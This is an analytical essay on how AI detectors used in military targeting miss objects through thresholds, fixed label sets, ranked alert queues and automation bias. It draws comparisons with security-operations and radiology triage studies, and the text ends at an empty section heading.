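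Officials now tend to talk about speed and volume. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in September 2026 that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran, as Harper reports. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of how a year is going is how quickly NGA runs its models, and that delays had fallen by 80 percent in a year. A faster model with the same threshold will still miss the same launchers.

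### Who chooses the setting

Letting users change a threshold is not difficult. Linker Vision's *Detection Settings*, the manual for a commercial product, describes a menu where users can set a different threshold for each class of object. With such a menu, an analyst could see anything that scores above 0.2 as a launcher, but trucks only if they score above 0.7.

If nobody deliberately chooses a threshold, the one used may simply follow the developer's conventions. Ultralytics, which makes a widely used family of detectors called YOLO, reports their precision and sensitivity at the threshold that maximizes F1, a score that combines the two with equal weight. For one small model on a standard set of photographs, that threshold is about 0.20. F1 doesn't account for the harm a missed target could do. In the tile example, F1 is 0.018 at the low threshold and 0.058 at the high one, so choosing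 between them by F1 means choosing the high threshold, which loses 40 targets, even if those targets are launchers.

The public record shows who builds Maven's models but not who sets their detection thresholds. NGA produced the computer-vision models, and in March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its Chief Digital and AI Office to take over the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS. Users can choose among algorithms, and when soldiers noticed that one did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it, according to Probasco. It is not clear whether users can also see or change the threshold.

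NGA takes 90 days to accredit a vision model, and a model that passes counts as vetted for operational use, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Any sensitivity that testers measure applies only at the threshold they used. If a busy unit later raises the threshold because it has too many flags to review, the model will find fewer targets but remain accredited.

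Pierson, NGA's former director for analysis, writes that there is "limited doctrine for handling confidence scores". She also wants software to make the first pass by default, with analysts having to justify scanning by hand. Her case is strong where there is far too much imagery for people to scan. Where analysts do still scan it, the change would remove a second chance to find targets the software missed. If an analyst with 80 percent sensitivity looked at every tile independently of the software, a target would escape only if both missed it. Together they would find 92 percent of targets (1 − 0.4 × 0.2), instead of the 48 percent found when the analyst sees only what the software flags (0.6 × 0.8). Real analysts would add less than that, because netting that hides a launcher from software often hides it from people too.

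## Fixed label sets and objects the classifier has no name for

Lowering the threshold can recover a launcher that scored 0.48 as a launcher, but it helps much less with an object that has no class of its own. Developers choose the list of classes, called the label set, before they train a detector, and the detector can only assign labels from that list. Early Maven models had 38 classes.

### Two ways to get a new object wrong

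If a drone films a type of rocket launcher that was not in the classifier's training images, the software may label it a truck. *Managing the unknown* (2023), a survey of the field, traces this error to the way a conventional classifier divides all possible inputs among its known classes, so that it assigns even an entirely unfamiliar object to one of them.

The software may instead treat the launcher as background, like grass or a road. Training encourages this because the images usually contain objects that were not on the list, so nobody labeled them, and a detector learns to ignore them (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery*).

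If the software labels a rocket launcher as a truck, it still draws a box around it, and an analyst who opens the image can see the rocket tubes and correct the label. If it treats the launcher as background, it draws no box, and the analyst has no label to correct.

### What a high score means

Many classifiers turn raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax. Bendale and Boult (2016), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, give it as:

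P(class j) = e^(v_j) / (e^(v_1) + e^(v_2) + … + e^(v_N))

Here v_j is the raw score for class j, and N is the number of classes. In an invented example with three classes, the classifier processes an ordinary truck and then the new launcher.

| | Tank | Truck | Known launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, ordinary truck | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Raw scores, new launcher | 0 | 5 | −1 |
| Softmax result for both | 0.7% | 99.1% | 0.2% |

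The new launcher looks much less like a truck to the classifier than the real truck does, with a raw truck score of 5 instead of 9. Both are still labeled "truck" at 99.1 percent, because softmax, the formula that converts scores to percentages, depends only on the differences between an object's scores. The percentages must add up to 100 across the available labels, which don't include "none of these". A result of 99.1 percent therefore means that "truck" fits far better than "tank" or "known launcher", which may also be true of an object that is none of the three.

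Detectors that score each class separately, or that have a background class, can avoid giving the launcher the wrong name. But if every class scores low, they draw no box around it.

A high score may not depend on the object. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network on a standard set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and it identified 99.1 percent correctly. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, and trained the network again. It still identified 73.3 percent correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The ground in the training and test images was evidently similar enough for the network to identify most of the vehicles without seeing them.

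### The Air Force test

The US Air Force had a similar surprise with an experimental target detector. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test, which Military Times dates to 2021. The detector first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then searched for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. It was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, while its own confidence was 90 percent.

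From an oblique angle, a sensor captures an object's side, including its height and profile, but from overhead most of that disappears and the outline of the top remains. The missile was on the detector's list, but from the new angle it was effectively a new object. Simpson blamed the training data. Rejecting low-confidence answers would not have helped much, because the wrong answers came with high confidence.

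The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the test does not show how much the angle alone hurt performance. Shaya's radar experiments isolated that effect by varying only the radar's downward viewing angle, with 40 types of civilian vehicle and the same number of training images each time. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83 to 89 percent on new images from that angle. On average, accuracy fell to 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees.

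Shaya also tried a case closer to military practice, where a reference library covers most vehicles from most angles but has gaps. Thirty vehicle types had training images at the test angle, and the other ten had images only from 45 degrees away. The network correctly named 9 percent of the images of those ten types and labeled 89.5 percent of them as one of the thirty. When no type had training images at the test angle, accuracy was 22.4 percent, so adding those images for most types made the network less accurate on the types that still lacked them. Apparently the network had learned to treat any vehicle seen from that angle as one of the thirty. It correctly named 69 percent of the images of those thirty types, so a tester who checked only them would not have noticed the problem.

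Since the collection angle is always known, Shaya proposes that the software should pass the decision to an analyst if the nearest library image of a candidate vehicle was taken from a very different angle. This safeguard seems sensible and doesn't require a better network, but it does require an analyst with enough time to make the decision.

### Open-set recognition

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues first formally defined the general problem in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013). An open-set classifier must be able to label an object "unknown" as well as assign it to a class it learned. In their example, a program learns a boundary that separates dogs from birds and frogs. It then labels a raccoon a dog because the raccoon falls on the dogs' side of the boundary, even though it is far from any dog in the training images.

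They call the region far from all training examples open space, and they measure the danger of labeling it:

open space risk = (open space labeled "dog") / (all space labeled "dog")

A program that accepted only exact copies of its training images would have almost no open space risk, but it would reject nearly every new image of a dog. Scheirer and colleagues therefore minimize a weighted sum of the open space risk and the error on the training data.

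They also measure how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

If a detector is trained on 38 classes, has to find all 38, and no other kinds of object appear, openness is zero. If 200 kinds appear in total, openness is 1 − √(76/238), or about 43 percent, and with 1,000 kinds it is 73 percent. This measure is hard to use in a war because an army can count the classes its detector was trained on but has to guess how many kinds of object will appear.

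### Rejecting what doesn't fit

Bendale and Boult found that rejecting any object whose best score is low helps somewhat, but that only a small fraction of unknown objects score low for every class. The new launcher scored 99.1 percent, so this rule would not reject it.

Their own method, OpenMax, works on the raw scores, where the 9 and the 5 are still different:

1. For each class, average the raw scores of the training images that the network classified correctly. This gives a typical pattern. A photo of a hammerhead shark, for instance, also raises the scores for other sharks and for whales.
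2. Measure how far those training images lie from the average, and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, measure the distance to the average pattern of each top-scoring class. The curve turns this distance into a probability that the image doesn't belong.
4. Lower the raw scores of those classes accordingly, and give what was removed to an extra class called "unknown".
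5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including "unknown". Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

In a test on 80,000 images, OpenMax handled 3,450 more correctly than a simple threshold did, a gain of about 4 percentage points. The test set included 30,000 images that were either from unfamiliar categories or artificially made to fool a network. OpenMax is weak on new objects that closely resemble known ones, such as an unfamiliar species of shark, and new military vehicles tend to resemble old ones. Later methods are much better. In a comparison in *SphOR* (2025), OpenMax scored 57.6 on the hardest set of photographs and the best method scored 83.0, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

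Out-of-distribution detection is a broader check on whether an input resembles the training data at all, so snow or a new sensor can also trigger it. *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification* (2026) shows why such a check is useful even for listed classes. When models trained on one collection of radar images classified ships in another, accuracy on fishing vessels fell to about zero, whichever collection they were trained on. One model's accuracy averaged 43 percent across the classes, but its wrong answers had higher uncertainty scores than its right ones about 76 percent of the time. The score is well short of reliable, but an analyst could use it to decide which labels to check.

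### Finding objects without naming them

All these methods start with an object the software has already picked out. To recover objects from the background, a detector needs a score for "objectness", the likelihood that a patch contains an object of any kind. Li and colleagues trained such a score on the known classes and penalized it for rising and falling with the class scores, because otherwise it would only learn what known objects look like. Their detector marks a patch as unknown if it looks like an object but its class is uncertain.

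The researchers tested the detector on aerial and satellite images after withholding the labels of some classes. The table's score for known classes, mean average precision (mAP), combines precision and sensitivity over many thresholds, so it isn't directly comparable with the last column.

| Image set | Known classes | Hidden classes | mAP, known classes | Share of hidden-class objects found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
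| DIOR | 16 | 4 | 71.3 | 52.9% |
| DOTA | 8 | 8 | 49.4 | 36.9% |
| NWPU VHR-10 | 8 | 2 | 89.1 | 58.9% |

This is a real improvement on the oldest method in the comparison, which found only 14 percent of the hidden objects in DIOR, but the new method still missed between 41 and 63 percent. In another test, with storage tanks, tennis courts and vehicles hidden, it found 55 percent and mistook only two objects for a known class. It apparently treated nearly all the rest as background.

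Even these figures may overstate the method's performance. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) points out that a detector can raise its score by marking almost everything as unknown, and therefore allows at most 100 boxes per image. At that limit, a unit that can review 2,000 flags a day would get through 20 images. The measures that Li and colleagues report do not include the share of "unknown" boxes that contain a real object. The hidden objects in such tests are also on somebody's list, because nobody could count them otherwise.

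Change detection software doesn't need a list of objects. It compares a new image with earlier ones of the same place and flags differences, such as new construction or vehicles in a field that used to be empty. Pierson treats change detection as a separate function from tracking known objects, and argues that China's advantage in watching the South China Sea comes from this kind of persistent monitoring and does not depend on identifying every ship perfectly. Anomaly detection applies the same idea to behavior, such as a ship loitering in an unusual place. Either method could catch the new launcher when it arrives, but neither helps much if the launcher was already there when the record began. Change detection can also flag irrelevant changes, such as harvests and snow.

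### Detectors that take words

An open-vocabulary detector searches for objects described in text instead of relying on a fixed list of labels. A user types "rocket launcher", and the software looks for parts of the image that match the words, even if its training data had no labeled launchers. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five such detectors that had learned mainly from photographs taken at ground level. The best one found 24.7 percent of the 86,558 objects in the test set, which covered 80 categories, and raised more than two false alarms for every hit.

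Another detector, Grounding DINO, found 218 objects when it had all 80 category names to choose from. It found 3,409 when it was given only the names of things in each picture, one at a time. Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between similar names is the main obstacle. But even with that help the detector missed 96 percent of the objects, so the unfamiliar view from above probably matters at least as much.

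Training on aerial images helps a lot. *DisDop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an mAP of 47.5 for its detector on a version of DOTA, though only 22.5 on the 80-category set. Models still do worse on categories they weren't trained on. *GeoSeg-OV* (2026) describes software that outlines regions of aerial images by category. Its outlines scored 54.0 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones in categories it had trained on, and 34.0 in new ones.

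With a good open-vocabulary detector, an analyst could search for a new launcher the day someone first reports it, without waiting for retraining. Someone still has to report it, because the detector, like a keyword selector, searches only for what users specify.

### Who writes the list

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wants to convert more of its analysts' recorded observations into training labels, and it has planned a labeling effort worth more than $700 million. Building on what analysts already report is efficient, but it also carries their past priorities into the software. (The agency hopes that generative AI will help it discover new types of object.)

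Maven's current label set does not appear to be public, but research data suggests how much the choice of labels matters. DIOR has separate classes for baseball fields, golf courses and tennis courts, but a single class, "vehicle", for everything from an ambulance to a tank. Shaya's radar set instead distinguishes ten military vehicles, so a classifier trained only on that set would have to label a school bus as one of them.

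Choosing a label set therefore means deciding what matters. If it includes launchers but not ambulances, a commander may see a launcher on the map and no sign of the ambulance parked beside it. The label "pickup" is correct for a truck with a machine gun bolted to the back, but it leaves out the gun. Surrender is even harder to capture with object labels. "Person" is the right label for a soldier both before and after he raises his hands, but the laws of war forbid attacking him once he has clearly surrendered.

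Some distinctions are not visible from above. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the US military missed a note identifying one target as a school. That failure involved a target database, and a detector that labeled the school "building" would have been correct.

Longer label lists would fill some of these gaps, but they also give the software more ways to be wrong. Tsourveloudis used 80 categories, including "vehicle", "passenger car", "small car" and "pickup truck", and one car could reasonably fit three of them.

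Fine-grained labels also go out of date. Pierson writes that an analyst often needs to know only that something is a tank, while someone choosing targets may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90, two Russian-made tanks, because the difference can have legal consequences and affect escalation. Armies modify their equipment, so a model trained on last year's images may not recognize this year's version. Secrecy rules often keep new images from developers, and the approval process can block changes to a model just when it needs retraining. An adversary can exploit these gaps. Pierson adds that newer models, which learn from broad collections of data, already need fewer hand-made labels.

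General labels stay accurate longer, since a modified T-90 is still a tank. Li and colleagues similarly note that a new type of destroyer is still a warship, and a warship is still a ship. If software could label an object "tank, type unknown", an analyst would at least see it and could work out the type.

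## Ranked alert queues and limited review time

Alert lists usually put the highest scores or the most urgent items at the top, so analysts may not see a launcher whose alert is too far down, even if it is marked with a yellow box and labeled correctly.

### A cut-off that nobody sets

In the earlier tile example, the stricter threshold left 1,960 flags a day, including 60 of the 100 real targets, for a team that could review 2,000. Suppose two of the four analysts are ill and the other two spend half the day on an urgent request, so the team reviews only 500 flags. If they start with the highest scores, the first 500 flags might include 40 real targets, and nobody would see the other 20 that passed the threshold.

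Sensitivity at a cut-off k measures this loss:

sensitivity at k = (real targets among the first k flags) / (all real targets)

Recall, the share of real items that analysts see, is 0.60 when they review 1,960 flags and 0.40 when they review 500. If the 500th flag scored 0.71, the team's effective threshold is 0.71, although nobody has changed the settings. The analysts may not notice that it was a bad day, because 8 percent of the flags they open are real instead of the usual 3 percent.

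Ranking still helps a great deal. If the team had opened 500 of the 1,960 flags at random, it would have seen about 15 targets instead of 40.

The chance that a reviewer reaches rank k is the share of shifts in which the team clears at least k flags. If the team clears only 500 flags on one day in five and the whole list on the other days, that chance is 100 percent down to rank 500 and 80 percent below it. With 40 targets in the top 500 and 20 further down, the team sees an average of 56 of the 60 targets a day (40 + 0.8 × 20). The targets it misses are always among the flags with the lowest scores, such as launchers under netting. Bad days are also more likely during an enemy offensive, which produces more flags and keeps the analysts busy with other requests. The cut-off is therefore likely to move up the list just when a missed launcher matters most.

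### Items nobody reaches

Companies' security operations centers, where staff investigate signs of computer intrusions, have similar queues and publish more about them than armies do. In their survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) define the "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which no analyst makes any decision. They recommend testing a ranking on its top k alerts, where k is the number the staff can handle in a day.

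The number of alerts an analyst can review, k, can be small. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a center where hundreds of high-priority alerts a day remained after automatic filtering. Analysts needed 10 to 20 minutes for each, so one analyst could investigate 24 to 48 in an eight-hour shift.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied four years of alerts at an American supercomputing center with a nine-person security team. The center's network monitor raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01 percent of them were connected to a successful attack. Four of the 11 successful attacks during those years could not be detected from the network alerts, so ranking the alerts differently would not have revealed them.

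*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes Microsoft's system for ranking security incidents, which are groups of related alerts. The system breaks each incident into components, such as the attack technique or the importance of the affected computer, and gives rare components more weight. The weight is roughly the logarithm of one divided by the component's frequency, so a component found in one of every 1,000 incidents counts about ten times as much as one found in half of all incidents. Microsoft's researchers then adjust some weights by hand.

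To test the system, experts read the entire queue at each of 1,000 organizations and picked the incidents that deserved attention first. The table shows how much of the experts' top ten also appeared in each ordering's top ten.

| Ordering | Share of the experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| By time | 13.7% |
| By severity | 52.1% |
| Microsoft's system | 92.8% |

If the queue were sorted by severity, as is common, an analyst with time for ten incidents would miss almost half of the important ones. The experts and the researchers who set the weights may share the same blind spots, so that figure reflects their agreement more than correctness. The system also gives new components no weight until the next daily training run, so an incident with an unfamiliar kind of evidence can stay low in the queue on the first day, when it may matter most.

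Staff seldom change the order they are given. In 354,403 sessions, users kept Microsoft's default order 97.4 percent of the time. They may have been satisfied with it or never thought about it.

The most detailed evidence about how far people read down a ranked list comes from studies of search engines. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked the eyes of 29 students as they used Google. The students looked at the first two results about equally often, but looked much less at results after about the sixth, which they had to scroll to see. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine and compared several explanations for the resulting clicks. The cascade model, in which people read from the top and leave at the first worthwhile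 result, best explained clicks at the top ranks.

If readers stop after each item with probability s, the chance of reaching rank k is (1 − s)^(k − 1). If s is 30 percent, about a quarter of readers reach the fifth item. Even if s is 1 percent, only 37 percent reach rank 100 and fewer than 1 percent reach rank 500.

These studies observed ordinary users who needed one good answer, whereas an analyst is supposed to find every launcher. Finding one should not end the analyst's search, though it may interrupt the search for an hour. *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) reports that position effects also vary with the kind of information people want, so the numbers from web searches probably don't carry over to imagery. The scrolling effect seems more likely to carry over, since analysts' screens are also limited in size.

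### Items reached too late

Hospitals eventually read nearly every X-ray, so a low rank mostly means delay. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can assist in triaging abnormal chest x-rays* (2019) describes a system that Giovanni Montana and colleagues trained on chest X-rays from two London hospitals. In a simulation with 15,887 images, they moved images up the queue if the software rated them critical or urgent, then compared the average delay with the actual average.

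| Type of X-ray | Actual delay (days) | Simulated delay with AI (days) | Change (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 11.2 | 2.7 | −8.5 |
| Urgent | 7.6 | 4.1 | −3.5 |
| Nonurgent | 11.9 | 4.4 | −7.5 |
| Normal | 7.5 | 13.0 | +5.5 |

Critical X-rays had been waiting longer than normal ones, so reordering the queue could shorten their wait considerably. But reordering added no radiologists, so as critical X-rays were read sooner, the wait for normal ones almost doubled.

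A long wait for X-rays rated normal is harmless if they really are normal. But the software recognized only 65 percent of critical cases as critical, and it rated one X-ray normal that showed a patch of diseased lung behind the heart. The average wait of 13 days for X-rays rated normal is not much longer than the 11.2 days critical cases used to wait, but it is nearly five times as long as the wait for a critical case the software recognizes.

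Ranking can also shorten the average wait while lengthening the longest one. In *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) simulated about a million X-rays with data from a Hamburg hospital. Ranking by urgency cut the average time to a report on a collapsed lung from 80 minutes to 36, but raised the longest time from 890 minutes to 1,178. The longest time rose because the software missed some cases and sent them to the end of the list.

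They then lowered the threshold so that the software missed 5 percent of collapsed lungs instead of 18 percent. The longest wait rose further, to 1,293 minutes, probably because the lower threshold also put many more false alarms ahead of the few cases the software still missed.

In the simulation, radiologists cleared the whole list once a day. Analysts may not clear a queue of satellite detections that often, and even a day's delay may give a mobile launcher time to move.

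Reading a flagged item sooner helps only if someone can act on it. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that switched AI ranking on or off at random by day in five English hospital groups, covering 93,326 X-rays. Ranking shortened the median time to a report from 47 hours to 34. The median time to a CT scan remained 53 days, and the time to a cancer diagnosis was 44 days with ranking and 46 without, a difference that could easily be chance. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting", Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. Similarly, better ranking may not help a military unit that has no drone free for a second look.

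The trial also suggests that a wrong rank did limited harm because radiologists read the low-ranked X-rays too. In 22 cancer cases, the software had rated the X-ray normal but the radiologist had not. These patients waited a median of 50 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal, a difference that could again be due to chance. A team that stops at rank 500 would miss any important alert wrongly ranked below that point.

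### Position and judgment

A person who reaches a low-ranked item may judge it less carefully. Joachims and colleagues secretly reversed the order of Google's top two results for some students. When independent judges rated the first displayed result as better, students clicked only the first result 15 times and only the second result once. When the judges preferred the second, students still clicked only the first result 10 times and only the second result 7 times. Both quality and position affected what students clicked, but the counts are tiny and the students were all undergraduates.

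*Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* reports a similar test with 30 science students. The most relevant result got 70 percent of first clicks when it was at the top of the list and 10 percent when it was at the bottom. The students may have trusted Google's ranking or stopped at the first result that seemed good enough. Trust would be the greater worry for a military queue, because an analyst who opens every flag could still assume that the one ranked 1,800th is probably unimportant.

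Other evidence suggests that rank affects people's judgment less than it affects their clicks. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018), a digital library shuffled its recommendations at random. Users still clicked more on the higher ones, but the most relevant item drew extra clicks at every position, 29 percent more on average. In *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023), people rated accurate results as equally trustworthy at every rank.

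In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists in Singapore read 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, then read them again at least four weeks later in an order set by AI and with software that drafted the reports. Their median time fell by 90 percent, from two minutes to 12 seconds, on X-rays that the AI rated normal, and by 36 percent on critical ones.

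Twelve seconds may be enough to review an X-ray of a healthy chest when the report is already written. But the study did not measure accuracy, and it changed the order, the labels and the drafting tool together, so it can't isolate the effect of position. Radiologists saved the most time on the X-rays where a wrong rating would be most dangerous.

In Microsoft's data, where the new ranking and a severity ranking would have produced different top tens, staff were 56 percent more likely to open the details of the incidents from the new ranking. But those incidents also appeared at the top of the screen, so the figure reflects position as well as merit, as Freitas and colleagues acknowledge.

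### Changing the order

The Hamburg team added an aging rule, which moves any X-ray to the front once it has waited for a set maximum time. The longest wait for a collapsed lung fell from 1,178 minutes to 979, while the average rose only from 35.6 to 38.5. This is a very good trade-off, but only for a team that usually keeps up with its queue. If analysts clear 500 of the 1,960 flags that arrive each day and the limit is one day, they will start the second day with 1,460 overdue flags. They would spend the whole shift on old, low-scoring flags while new high-scoring ones pile up.

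Random slots are useful even with a permanent backlog. Suppose the team fills the last 50 of its 500 daily places with flags drawn at random from the 1,510 outside the first 450. If those 1,510 flags include 22 targets, the random draws find 0.7 on average (50 × 22/1,510). If filling the 50 places by rank would have found two, the team loses a little over one target a day. After 20 days, it has opened 1,000 randomly chosen flags and can roughly estimate how many targets it is leaving behind. *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?* suggests partly random rankings as a remedy for another problem, familiar from political news feeds, in which items at the top get more clicks and the clicks keep them there.

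Rotation does even less harm to the ranking if it is limited to flags with nearly equal scores. The difference between 0.62 and 0.61 is mostly noise, so shuffling such flags loses almost nothing, and it stops the same kind of object from always coming up when the analyst is tired. However, it brings few flags from far below the cut-off into review. Rotating the whole list would reach them, but the analyst would have to open many poor flags first.

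Quotas reserve places in the queue for an area or a class of object. If a detector does worse in forest than in desert, all the forest flags may fall below the cut-off. Reserving 100 of the 500 places for the forest prevents this but displaces stronger flags from elsewhere. Someone also has to choose the shares and revise them when the front line moves.

Quotas also help against an enemy who knows about the queue. A few hundred cheap decoys with high scores could push real launchers below the cut-off, and the enemy wouldn't have to hide any of the launchers. With a quota for each area, decoys in one valley could crowd out only that valley's flags. Microsoft's system has a comparable defense against inflated scores. Some security alerts carry as many as 94 attack-technique tags, so the system counts only the three rarest components of each type.

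### Summaries as rankings

Language models can condense a queue of alerts into a paragraph. CSIS describes a March 2026 example from Palantir in which an AI agent received detections from drone sensors, produced insights and recommended next steps. The Maven Smart System also ranks the aircraft and other weapons available for a strike, so a summary can narrow the choice of targets before the system ranks the options for striking them.

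A summary works as a ranked list cut off after very few items. If it describes 20 of the 1,960 flags one by one, it can include at most 20 of the 100 targets. The reader cannot see how the omitted flags ranked or scroll down to number 21. The wording of the request may also change which flags are included, since "anything unusual near the bridge" and "possible launchers near the bridge" could bring up different detections.

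Summaries can also combine related detections that a ranked list would leave separate. For example, eleven weak detections of trucks, ranked between 600 and 1,900, might together show a convoy that returns to the same wood every night. A model that identifies the pattern could report all eleven to an analyst in one sentence. If models can do this reliably, it could be the best solution so far to the problem of low-scoring targets.

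For language-model tools in security centers, Ndichu and colleagues recommend measuring invented facts, time saved, analysts' workload and resistance to hidden instructions in the data. Their list does not include omissions. A unit could measure these by giving the model a day's flags that include known launchers, some at the top and some at rank 1,500, and counting how many of the launchers appear in the summary.

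## What analysts miss when the machine gives no cue

An analyst can miss a launcher that is visible on the screen. Suppose the software draws a yellow box around a truck on a road but doesn't mark a launcher under netting at the edge of a nearby wood. The analyst has the whole image and might well have found the launcher without the software. But the box is a cue, a mark that directs attention, and cues change how people treat the unmarked parts of an image.

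### Omission, commission and complacency

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it, as when an analyst overlooks the unmarked launcher. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction or warning without checking it, or despite evidence against it, as when an analyst confirms a box around a haystack as a launcher.

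Both are signs of automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search and judgment. Complacency usually has the narrower meaning of checking too little because the machine normally does well. A complacent analyst never looks at the wood. Another analyst might search, look at the netting, and still decide that it is nothing because the machine drew no box around it.

Eye-tracking can help distinguish search errors, where the eyes never land on the target, from recognition errors, where they land on it and move on. In two experiments reported in *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*, marking every possible target reduced misses of the faintest targets by reducing search errors. The marks apparently did not help people recognize targets once they had looked at them.

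### The flight simulation

Skitka's group and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, wanted to know whether automation causes omission errors or people would miss the same things anyway. In one experiment, 80 students did a simplified version of an airline pilot's job. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. Each student faced 100 events, and the aid failed to announce six of them.

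Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3 percent. (The abstract of *Automation* puts the aided group's accuracy on these events at 65 percent, but the average in the text implies 59.)

The experimenters had warned the aided students that the aid could miss events and that the gauges were always right. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Evidently they did not need to trust the aid much to watch the gauges less. On six other events, the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, and the students followed the aid an average of 3.92 times.

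The aid still helped overall. On the 88 events where it was right, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 83, and students without it to 72. Over all 100 events, the averages were 89 and 84.

### Tanks, soldiers and a nuclear device

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull tested cues in a military search task in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (1998). Eight soldiers and eight civilians searched hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed to every tank and half of the mines, but never to a soldier. In one trial in ten, a nuclear device also appeared close to a tank or a soldier. It stood out more from the background than the other targets, and the researchers had told participants that reporting it took priority.

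Participants found the device 72 percent of the time when it was near an uncued soldier, but only 53 percent when it was near a cued tank. People also miss things because they are rare, but the device was equally rare in both situations, so rarity can't explain the gap. Psychologists call this effect attentional tunneling. The cues were always correct and greatly shortened the search for mines.

Each trial ended when the participant reported one object. Someone who followed the arrow to a tank therefore had less time to come across the device, so part of the gap may come from shorter searches rather than narrower attention. The result is much the same for an analyst with a long queue, because confirming the boxed truck is a natural point to move on to the next image.

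A follow-up experiment, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), put 16 military personnel in control of a simulated drone. Cues that were right 75 percent of the time helped less with expected targets than cues that were always right, but they also drew less attention away from unexpected ones. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) also found that people noticed more unexpected targets when cues were only partly reliable. A better detector may therefore make its few misses harder for people to catch.

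The evidence for tunneling is mixed. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments, on a desktop screen, in an augmented-reality headset and in virtual reality. Cues made searches more efficient in all three, and people tended to follow wrong cues blindly, but there was only a trend toward missing important uncued targets.

### Cancers the AI did not mark

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's national breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI system that marked any region scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers had chosen many cases that the AI got wrong. It failed to mark the cancer in 14 and marked healthy tissue in another 14.

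Of the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the typical reader found ten without AI and five or six with it, a drop in median sensitivity from 71 percent to 39 percent.

Their eye movements changed much less, from 0.47 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second to 0.44. Over half a minute, that is about one fewer. The researchers' own explanation, which Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes, is that the readers put less effort into the search. This may be part of it, but the change looks too small to account for nearly half of the detections. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and let it pass. The overall rate cannot settle this, because it does not show where they looked. (AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* also reports shorter fixations on the missed cancers, but the abstract by Taib and colleagues links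 those to the false alarms.)

Part of the drop in sensitivity may have come from readers becoming more reluctant to call women back, rather than from the missing marks. In the 14 healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent, so readers reported fewer suspicious findings in both sets of cases. The unaided round always came first, and no comparison group read the cases twice without AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the missing marks from a general reluctance to call women back.

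The AI's low scores may also have reassured readers that a spot was probably harmless. In one healthy case, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without the AI, but only two did so after the AI had drawn three marks with scores between 10 and 35.

Even if half of the drop had another cause, the rest would be a large effect for such experienced readers. How often the effect matters in practice depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. The AI missed 14 of 40 cancers in this test set, far more than a good system should miss in a clinic.

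### Marks in the wrong place

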